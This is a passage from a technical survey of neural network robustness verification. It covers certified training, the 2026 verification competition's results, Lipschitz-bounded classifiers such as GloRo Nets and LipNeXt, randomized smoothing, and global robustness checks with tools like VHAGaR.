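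How much splitting adds depends on the network. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues organised, the entrant SuperSimple ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It proved 120 of the 121 requirements that α,β-CROWN proved on a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of the 139 that α,β-CROWN proved on ACAS Xu. Over the main track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. These totals slightly understate what SuperSimple can do, because several benchmarks leave out the images that plain CROWN can already handle.

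### Training the network to be provable

The difficulty of a proof depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. The network 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(z + 0.5)) equals m(z) for every z. Here ReLU(z + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5, so 0.5 minus it lies between −1 and 0.5, and the outer ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The margin therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Intervals alone give the exact minimum, 0.1, because this version doesn't rely on two large terms cancelling. On the original network, which does, they gave −0.9.

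*Certified training* steers a network towards weights of this kind. For each training image, the program uses intervals to bound the current network's logits over the whole box of allowed changes. It then takes the worst logits within those bounds, with the true class at its lowest and every rival at its highest, and computes the ordinary training loss on them. This loss is an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the box, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it. A network trained this way is easy to prove things about but less accurate, because the intervals widen as the weights grow in absolute size, so the loss penalises large weights even where they would help to tell the classes apart.

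MTL-IBP softens the penalty by mixing two losses:

(1 − w) · (loss on an image altered by an attack) + w · (interval loss), with w between 0 and 1.

A small w lets the network keep more accuracy, but the proof then requires branch and bound because intervals no longer suffice. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used MTL-IBP to train six networks for it, some on CIFAR-10 and some on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The "wide" networks have more neurons per layer.

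| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

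Networks trained without regard to provability easily exceed 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training for a guarantee at a radius of 2/255 lowers accuracy noticeably. At 8/255 the loss is severe, with the network misclassifying more than four in ten unaltered photographs and the guarantee covering only about a third of the test set.

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has almost six points less certified accuracy than the normal one, but the gap is probably an artefact of the verifier, α,β-CROWN. The verifier found a harmful change for nearly the same share of images in both networks, 10.9 per cent for the normal one and 10.8 per cent for the wide one. These shares are the correctly classified images minus the certified ones and the timeouts. If every timed-out image turned out to be safe, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.6 per cent against 72.6. The timeout column therefore matters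 when choosing between networks by certified accuracy. The 2,994 timeouts among the 60,000 runs also took almost 35 days of computing without producing a result.

If the requirement were a positive δ, the same networks would do no better and probably worse.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, most of which had a single graphics card. Anybody could propose a benchmark, which is a set of networks, requirements and time limits. The regular track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 instances in total. Another six benchmarks formed an extended track. On each benchmark, the best tool receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

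| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | mixture of most methods above | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | satisfiability with linear bounds | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
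| 7 | Bright | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds only | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | bounds, branch and bound | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | sampling | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 |

A star set is a zonotope with extra linear constraints on its unknowns. Some of the "proved" results behind these scores are not strict proofs. SobolBox estimates the output range from samples, and its developer calls such verdicts unsound, while NNV has a mode that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

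α,β-CROWN has now won six years running. The newcomer in second place is more surprising. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it finished less than three per cent behind the winner with no recorded wrong verdict. In the year before, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, NeuralSAT had come second. The methods in Vibecheck are mostly published ones, so its result says more about how cheap it has become to build a strong verifier than about new mathematics.

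The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent of the track, but in 1,182 of them it refuted the requirement rather than proving it. On the three road-sign networks, it solved 36 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the 45. Almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose text classifiers have about 4,000 parameters each, and two tools solved every safeNLP instance. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91 per cent. Of the 209 instances it left open, 190 belong to five image-classification benchmarks.

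The α,β-CROWN team also has an advantage, because teams may tune their tools to the benchmarks and it proposed or helped propose at least seven of the 24. Someone with a new network and no expert to tune the tool should expect weaker results. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future years.

### How large a network can be

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports that interval and zonotope methods had handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for this network, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The CIFAR-100 networks have at most 3.8 million parameters, yet 40 of their 200 instances remained unresolved. Parameter count is a poor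 guide to difficulty because the size of the input set, the training method and the number of unstable neurons can matter more.

Memory is a separate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone fill 4 gigabytes. Splitting both the weights and the bounds between two cards halved the peak memory on a shallow network, but produced the looser bounds described earlier. Splitting only the stored weights cut the peak by 34 to 39 per cent and left every bound identical to the last bit. During branch and bound, though, the tuned slopes take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights doesn't remove the bottleneck.

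Transformers, the design behind current language models, are much harder to verify. Their central step, *attention*, computes for each piece of the input how strongly to weigh every other piece. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies a softmax inside the network, so straight lines fit badly in many places. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with an easier operation. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit.

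ACT reported proofs for all 200, which would be a remarkable advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it. Its designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeds, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof every time would look perfect. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verdicts. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts elsewhere and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, compared with the winner's 127. It seems wise to wait for an independent check.

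Several groups are working on tighter bounds for attention, as in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible gain with a numerical example. Suppose three attention weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal at 0.5. But softmax weights add up to 1, and the three lower ends already do, so the only possible values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the largest weight leads by 0.2. Treating the ranges separately repeats the mistake behind the −0.9 bound, and the remedy is again to keep track of how the quantities are related.

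Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in versions with 124 and 355 million parameters. They mostly certified which word or word fragment a part of the network attends to most, rather than the margin of a final decision. On the larger version, they certified 41.1 per cent of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, and a search for counterexamples showed that at most 90.9 per cent could be certified. They certified the output itself in at least 90 per cent of cases on BERT-tiny, a very small network that sorts film-review sentences into positive and negative.

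The researchers call all their certified results sound, but for anything that passes through several layers they estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search over 450 combinations of sample and radius found no counterexample, which is encouraging but isn't a proof. Their results for the first attention layer don't depend on this estimate. The certified sets of inputs are also tiny. The networks turn each word into a list of numbers, and the radii of 0.001 to 0.002 allow those numbers to move only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest other word, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word.

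*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from real rewordings instead, as safeNLP does, and draws the smallest box around the values they produce at a given block of layers. The formal check covers only that block and takes a median of 1.4 minutes per sample and block on a laptop. Checking each of the 12 blocks in the smaller version of GPT-2 would amount to a proof for the whole model only if every possible output of one block fell inside the box assumed for the next.

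## Building classifiers whose margin can be certified cheaply

A verifier must run a new search for each input and may take minutes without reaching an answer, which is too slow for a car that must act on a photograph immediately. Designers can avoid this search by building a classifier that supplies a *certificate* with each prediction, which is a distance from the input within which the decision provably cannot change. They can limit how quickly the logits change as the input changes, or classify many noisy copies of the input and count the votes for each class. Both designs normally measure distance in the L2 norm.

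### From a margin to a safe distance

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a network is an upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. When the input moves a distance d, the vector of logits moves by at most L·d.

Suppose that the winning logit falls by a and a rival's rises by b. Together they have moved √(a² + b²), which can't exceed L·d, and the gap between them has closed by a + b. That sum is largest when a and b are equal, at L·d/√2 each, so the gap closes by at most √2·L·d. If the margin is m, the decision therefore holds at every distance below

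r = m / (√2 · L).

A margin of 0.8 and a constant of 1 give a radius of about 0.57. If the margin has to stay above some δ, m − δ replaces m. With δ = 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.35. Doubling all the logits doubles both the margin and the constant, so the radius doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

The network's Lipschitz constant also limits how far its confidence can fall. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, correcting earlier papers that gave it as 1. So if a network with a constant of 1 classifies an input with confidence 0.90, its confidence in that class stays at or above 0.80 for every input within a distance of 0.2.

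All this takes one run of the network once L is known. A quick estimate of L is the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU layer has a constant of 1, and a layer of weights has a constant equal to its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. The product is often far too high, because it combines the layers' maximum stretches as if they all occurred in the same direction. In the two-ReLU network of the previous section, copying z into two neurons stretches distances by √2, and subtracting one neuron from the other can stretch them by √2 again. The product for the margin is therefore 2, although the margin never changes faster than z itself. At z = 0, where the margin is 0.6, the product certifies a radius of 0.3, even though no input changes the decision.

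The estimated Lipschitz bound can be useless on real networks. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, got a bound of around ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about a millionth.

A better estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant wouldn't help if the network's output really does change quickly with its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a review of ten years of work on the subject, plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a constant of 1 certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

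### Constraining the layers

If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network. Dividing the weights by a large number would achieve this, but it would also shrink the margins. Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve distances, so they use *orthogonal* weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint. The oldest kind adds a penalty to the training loss, such as the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero only when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Because training must also reduce classification errors, the weights usually end up only close to orthogonal, so the constant isn't strictly guaranteed. Most researchers instead compute the weights from unconstrained numbers θ, using a formula that always gives a matrix that satisfies the constraint. One is exp(θ − θᵀ), which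 for a two-by-two matrix is a rotation. Training can then adjust θ freely, but it has to evaluate the formula at every step. A third group changes the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The activation functions between the weight layers also matter. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it discards negative values and so brings many inputs closer together. MinMax, an alternative, takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller, so it keeps both. Leino and colleagues got clearly better results with MinMax than with ReLU.

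Leino and colleagues prove that a single limit on steepness everywhere need not, in principle, rule out good classifiers. If a network's steepness near each point of a finite set is low enough to certify that point, then another network exists that classifies all the points the same way and certifies every one of them with a single global limit on steepness. The proof constructs a function that grows with the distance from the decision boundary. Training may still fail to find such a network.

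### GloRo Nets and the "not certified" class

Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets build the check into the output. For a chosen radius ε, the network gets one extra class, "not certified", with the logit

z_⊥ = max over i ≠ y of [ z_i + (K_i + K_y)·ε ],

where y is the winning class and K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i alone. The formula lets each rival rise, and the winner fall, by as much as the constants allow. If z_y is still larger than z_⊥, no rival can overtake within ε.

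If the network that produced the earlier stop-sign logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the extra logit at ε = 0.5 is 2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.5. This is below 4.0, so "stop" is certified. At ε = 1 the extra logit is 4.5, and the network outputs "not certified". That is overcautious, because the top two logits can't both change by the full ε at once. A tighter version directly bounds how much the gap between them can change, which replaces the 2 by √2. The extra logit is then 3.91, so "stop" is certified at ε = 1 too.

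Training needs few changes. The program treats the extra class as an ordinary class that is never the right answer, so the loss penalises every image that the network misclassifies or can't certify. This made the networks far less steep. On CIFAR-10 the bound on the constant fell from around ten million to 15.8. A search found places where the network is as steep as 11.0, so the bound is at most about 44 per cent too high. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

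A CIFAR-10 network built for certification classified 77.0 per cent of the test images correctly and certified 58.4 per cent at a radius of 36/255. An ordinary network of the same design classified 85.7 per cent correctly but certified none. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds.

### LipNeXt and the state of the field

Most earlier systems of this kind had 32 million parameters or fewer, largely because keeping the weights orthogonal took so much computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) went up to two billion. Its training algorithm multiplies each weight matrix by the exponential of a matrix A, which is small enough that the first three terms of the exponential's series, I + A + A²/2, are usually accurate enough. After each pass through the data, the algorithm resets every weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

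LipNeXt also drops convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels with learned weights. The researchers prove that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values) preserves all distances only if it just shifts the grid, with or without reversing the sign of its values. So LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and does the mixing with the orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

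The table gives results on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. BRONet and LiResNet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. The two LipNeXt rows are for separate networks, each trained for its own radius.

| L2 radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
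| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 per cent at the smaller radius. That is true when BRONet is trained on the same data, but the lead falls to half a point over the version also trained on artificially generated images. The gain at radius 1 is larger, at eight points, though the network it was compared with was about forty times smaller. They also report 51.7 per cent clean and 30.0 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1, but these figures come from scaling experiments on only 400 of the classes. On all 1,000, a network of the same depth and width reached 40.2 and 21.1 per cent.

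More data seems to matter as much as more parameters. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network without adding images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. A network of 512 million parameters trained with generated images reached 92.7 per cent clean accuracy and 81.7 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, so the guarantee now involves almost no loss of accuracy at that small radius. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent to certified accuracy, but they doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

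Transformers are the largest gap in the field. The multiplication inside attention lets its steepness grow without limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Replacements with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Researchers have extended the approach to image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and to text, where the radius is a number of edits.

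The certificate assumes that the computed constant really is an upper limit, which rounding and unfinished calculations can undermine.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To classify an input, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats. It then returns the class that f outputs most often.

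Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the leading class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For noise of 0.5 and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

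The reason is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and f answers "stop" on 90 per cent of it. The cloud moves with the input. In the worst case, the 10 per cent that f classifies as "yield" lies directly in the path of the move, behind a flat boundary 1.28σ = 0.64 away. After a move of 0.3, the share of "stop" is still at least 75 per cent, and it falls to half only when the input reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that no arrangement is worse than this one, and that the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius. Earlier derivations, some of which used differential privacy, a theory developed to protect individual records, gave smaller radii. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, reports that worst-case analyses like Cohen and colleagues' have performed best.

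Smoothing therefore also guarantees a minimum confidence, if confidence means the share of the vote and not the softmax output of f. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is a Lipschitz method too. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The gap between these values for the two leading classes is 2.56 in the example and shrinks by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit of distance, so closing it takes a distance of at least 0.64, the same figure as before.

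Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A small pilot batch of noisy copies picks the candidate class. The program then counts how often f returns that class on a much larger batch, typically 10,000 to 100,000 copies, and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to turn the count into a lower bound on the class's probability, p_A. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, commonly 0.001. Most programs also assign all the remaining probability to a single rival class, which gives R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies are classified as "stop", the lower bound is 0.890 and the radius is 0.61.

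The number of copies limits the radius even when every copy agrees. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

If the lower bound is 0.5 or less, the program cannot certify a radius and abstains. Some of these abstentions happen because it assumes a single rival class. With bounds of 0.45 for the top class and 0.30 for the runner-up, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.10. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure.

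A program may also abstain on an input within the certified radius, because near the edge the vote may be almost tied and the program may not be able to determine which class leads. The guarantee applies only to g, so a company that certifies g and then deploys f to save computation has no guarantee.

Hu and colleagues object that an error probability α of 0.1 per cent is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more copies. The second objection is overstated, because when all the copies agree, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. The basic computing time is harder to avoid. Leino and colleagues needed more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set by smoothing, about 3.7 seconds per image.

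The freedom to use any f is also more limited than the theorem suggests. An f that has seen only clean images tends to give erratic answers under noise, and certified accuracy drops sharply, so users normally retrain it on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show both effects:

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
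|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this classifier from 2019 has almost 15 points more certified accuracy than LipNeXt. Most evaluations of smoothing use at most 1,000 test images because certification takes so much computation, but the sampling error with that many images is only a few points, too little to explain the gap. Smoothing has improved since 2019, mainly through diffusion models that remove the noise before f classifies the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still ranks smoothing as the state of the art in certification because it works on large networks of any design.

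In recent work, Lin and colleagues try to reduce the computation that certification requires. They run the network once, approximate it by a linear function near the input, and use that to estimate how the logits would vary under noise. They then sample from the estimated distribution instead of running the network again. They report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with close to a tenth of the computation, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their statistical bound covers only the error from sampling the estimated distribution. If the real network's logits are distributed differently, the probability that the certificate is wrong could exceed α. They offer a theoretical argument for the certificate's validity, which a user should check before treating the certificate as equivalent to one from standard smoothing.

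### Compared with verifying an ordinary network

The accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10. The verified network was trained with certified training, because it is usually too hard to prove anything about networks trained without it. The smoothing figures come from Leino and colleagues (2021).

| | Verification | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds | any condition the verifier accepts | margin and decision | decision of the vote, with error probability α |
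| Cost per input | up to the time limit, here 1,000 seconds | one run of the network | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Input set | any set the verifier accepts, often an L∞ box | L2 ball | L2 ball; variants for other norms |
| Clean accuracy | 83.5% | 85.0% | 74.1% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.0% at L∞ 2/255 | 73.2% at L2 36/255 | 64.2% at L2 36/255 |

The certified accuracies in the first two columns can't be ranked against each other, because neither input set contains the other. An L2 radius of 36/255 lets a single pixel value change by 36/255, which the L∞ box forbids. The box lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 2/255 together, an L2 distance of about 111/255. Even with generated training images, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255, slightly too small to cover the box, is 55.8 per cent. On this evidence, certified training followed by a verifier is the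 better choice for a requirement stated as a box. Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer constants is loose under the L∞ norm, so switching the Lipschitz method to that norm doesn't help much.

L2 radii also cover smaller changes than they seem to. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 1 allows one value to change from black to full brightness, but a change spread evenly across the image can shift each value by only about two thirds of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A small rotation or a change in lighting usually produces an L2 change much larger than 1. Verification can cover such changes if the network is small enough.

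Verification and smoothing can both work on an existing network without changing it, though smoothing then usually needs a separate model to remove the noise first. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier needs a new design and new training, and its accuracy on ImageNet is 57 per cent, compared with well over 80 for ordinary classifiers. But it is the only one of the three that can certify every new photograph deterministically as fast as it classifies it.

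## Guarantees that cover every input, not only the neighbourhood of test examples

A Lipschitz-bounded classifier can certify each photograph as it arrives, but nobody knows beforehand which photographs will get a useful certificate. We can't learn this from proofs for boxes around test images either, and *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) points out that more boxes won't help much. Images have too many dimensions for a finite set of boxes to cover the space, and stability in the boxes already checked doesn't imply stability in any other.

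No useful classifier can give the same class to every pair of inputs within a distance ε of each other, so a guarantee that covers every input cannot simply require this. The classifier's decision has to change somewhere between a stop sign and a yield sign, and inputs just either side of that point get different classes.

Some researchers limit how far the outputs can move instead. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines such a limit over a whole box of inputs, using two parameters, ε and δ. If no logit can move by more than δ when the input moves by ε, every input with a margin above 2δ keeps its class. Like GloRo Nets with their "not certified" class, this approach guarantees stability only where the margin is large enough.

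### Requiring stability only where the classifier is confident

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, made this the definition. Write c(x) for the class the network chooses and conf(x) for its confidence in that class. The network is globally robust for a distance ε and a threshold τ if

for all x and x′: when x′ is within ε of x and conf(x) > τ, then c(x′) = c(x).

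Suppose a classifier has a single input x and two classes, with logits x and 0. The boundary is at x = 0. At a distance of 1 from it, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1 per cent, so this is the lowest threshold at which the property holds for ε = 1. For ε = 1.5, the lowest threshold is 81.8 per cent.

The proof takes a lot of computation but is done only once. After that, the user only has to compare the network's confidence on each new input with τ. The guarantee applies even though a deployed system receives the disturbed input rather than the clean one, because distance is symmetric. If noise moved the input by at most ε and the network's confidence on the disturbed input is above τ, the clean input would have got the same class.

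### Checking two copies of the network together

Verifiers normally follow one input through a network, but this property concerns two. Athavale and colleagues therefore combine two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate inputs, into one larger network. They use Marabou to search for two inputs that lie within ε of each other and get different classes, with a confidence above τ for the first. If no such pair exists, the property holds. Marabou cannot directly compare two classes, so they run separate queries for each class that the first copy could output.

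Marabou can't handle softmax either. The researchers replace all the rival logits with the largest one plus a correction, which gives the same upper and lower bounds on the confidence as the earlier conversion into a logit gap. The remaining curve becomes 35 straight segments, each accurate to within 0.005. Leaving those segments aside, the two bounds for K classes differ by at most

(K − 2) / (√(K − 1) + 1)².

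The largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on confidence is 0 for two classes, 0.171 for three, 0.333 for five and 0.5 for ten, so the method only suits networks with few outputs. Certifying a three-class network for confidences above 0.9 means running the check at 0.9 − 0.171 = 0.729. This is much too cautious for high thresholds, because the bounds are furthest apart near a confidence of one half. With three classes, for example, when the upper bound is 0.999, the lower one is 0.998.

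They tried the method on four networks of up to 50 neurons, each of which classifies records from a small table of personal data. The German Credit network sorts 1,000 loan applicants into good and bad risks and is right 71 per cent of the time. For input distances from 0.001 to 1, it had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and passed above 0.75. To find the lowest threshold that passes, the program starts at 0.5, tries 0.75 if that fails, and keeps halving the interval until the answer is accurate to 0.05. For this network, it returned 0.75 in 45 seconds. The other three networks passed at every threshold above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

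The same method can test fairness, by requiring the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute and be close in everything else. The researchers trained a three-class network on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that judges and parole officers use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99 within half a minute, and reported a proof at 0.999 after almost three hours. The network's real confidence on the reported counterexample was 0.969. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the network is fair above 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, and that they can't determine whether it is fair between those values.

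These figures don't quite fit the procedure. By the bounds above, an input with a real confidence of 0.969 has an approximate confidence of at least 0.93, so a check at 0.999 − 0.171 = 0.828 would have found it instead of ending in a proof. Perhaps the researchers ran the check at 0.999. In that case the segments' error of 0.005 is larger than the distance from 0.999 to 1, so anyone who needs this verdict should run the check again. Running the network confirms the counterexample either way.

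### The smallest margin that is safe everywhere

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by stating the threshold as a margin. Given a class y and a set of permitted changes, their tool VHAGaR searches for the smallest δ such that no permitted change alters the class of any input classified as y with a margin of at least δ.

A solver can't work directly with a condition on infinitely many inputs, so VHAGaR searches for the largest margin at which some input still changes class. The smallest safe margin is one numerical step above that. This is a mixed-integer problem, like those for single boxes, but with two copies of the network. Each ReLU therefore needs two switches instead of one, which squares the worst-case number of combinations.

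Two shortcuts make this manageable. The first uses relations between neurons in the two copies. If the change blackens one pixel, any first-layer neuron that doesn't take that pixel as input has the same value in both copies, so one switch can serve for both. VHAGaR carries such equalities, along with inequalities, forward through the layers. The second shortcut is an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and raises their margins while keeping them vulnerable. The solver uses the best result as a starting point. On two networks that classify digits, the shortcuts together made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as the plain encoding.

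The solver can be stopped at any time and then gives a lower and an upper bound on δ, but only the upper bound is a guarantee. The researchers tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, with a limit of three hours per pair of classes. The table shows the bounds for a digit network of 550 neurons as percentages of the largest margin the network can give any input, averaged over pairs of classes.

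| Permitted change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 9% | 0.8 |
| any change to a patch of up to 3 × 3 near the centre | 13% | 13% | 0.8 |
| brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 15% | 22% | 180 |
| black 9 × 9 square near the centre | 36% | 36% | 1.2 |
| every pixel changed by up to 0.05 | 23% | 44% | 180 |
| every pixel changed by up to 0.1 | 49% | 59% | 166 |
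| rotation by 10 degrees | 80% | 81% | 1.6 |
| shift of 1 to 3 pixels along both axes | 93% | 93% | 3.8 |

VHAGaR also handles changes in contrast. The researchers extended Marabou to search for the same margin, but it mostly ended with upper bounds above 100 per cent, which guarantee nothing.

The largest margin on any image in the dataset is 30 per cent on the same scale. For the larger square, the rotation and the shift, the lower bounds on the safe margin are already above that, so the guarantee typically covers no image in the dataset. A faster solver wouldn't change this. Training on adversarial examples can help. A smaller digit network trained this way has a safe margin of 58 per cent for pixel changes of 0.05, and its margins on dataset images reach 73 per cent.

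Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high margins for rotation and shift counterintuitive. They may be high partly because the requirement covers every possible array of pixels, including meaningless noise, since nobody has a formal description of the images that look like digits. For the black 9 × 9 square, the highest margin at which any of 70,000 dataset images changed class was 9 per cent, while inputs outside the dataset can change class at margins of up to 36 per cent.

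The results for single pairs of classes can be more useful than the averages. If the network classifies an image as a 5 with a margin above 2 logits, placing a black 5 × 5 square near the centre can't change the classification to a 4, but ruling out a change to a 0 takes a margin above 13 logits. A user who cares about only one confusion may therefore be able to use a much lower threshold.

The guarantee is harder to use against squares and patches than against small noise, because it applies to the margin on the picture before the change, and a camera that photographs a sign with a sticker on it never records the clean sign. With small noise, the user can apply the test to the picture received, because changing every pixel by up to 0.05 can be undone by another change of the same kind. Blackening a square can't be undone by blackening another, and a large margin on the blackened picture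 proves nothing about the original.

### Larger networks and a weaker condition

Some of the same researchers later introduced a faster tool, TwoSafe, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026). It adapts VeryDiff, a tool for comparing two networks on the same input, to compare one network on two inputs.

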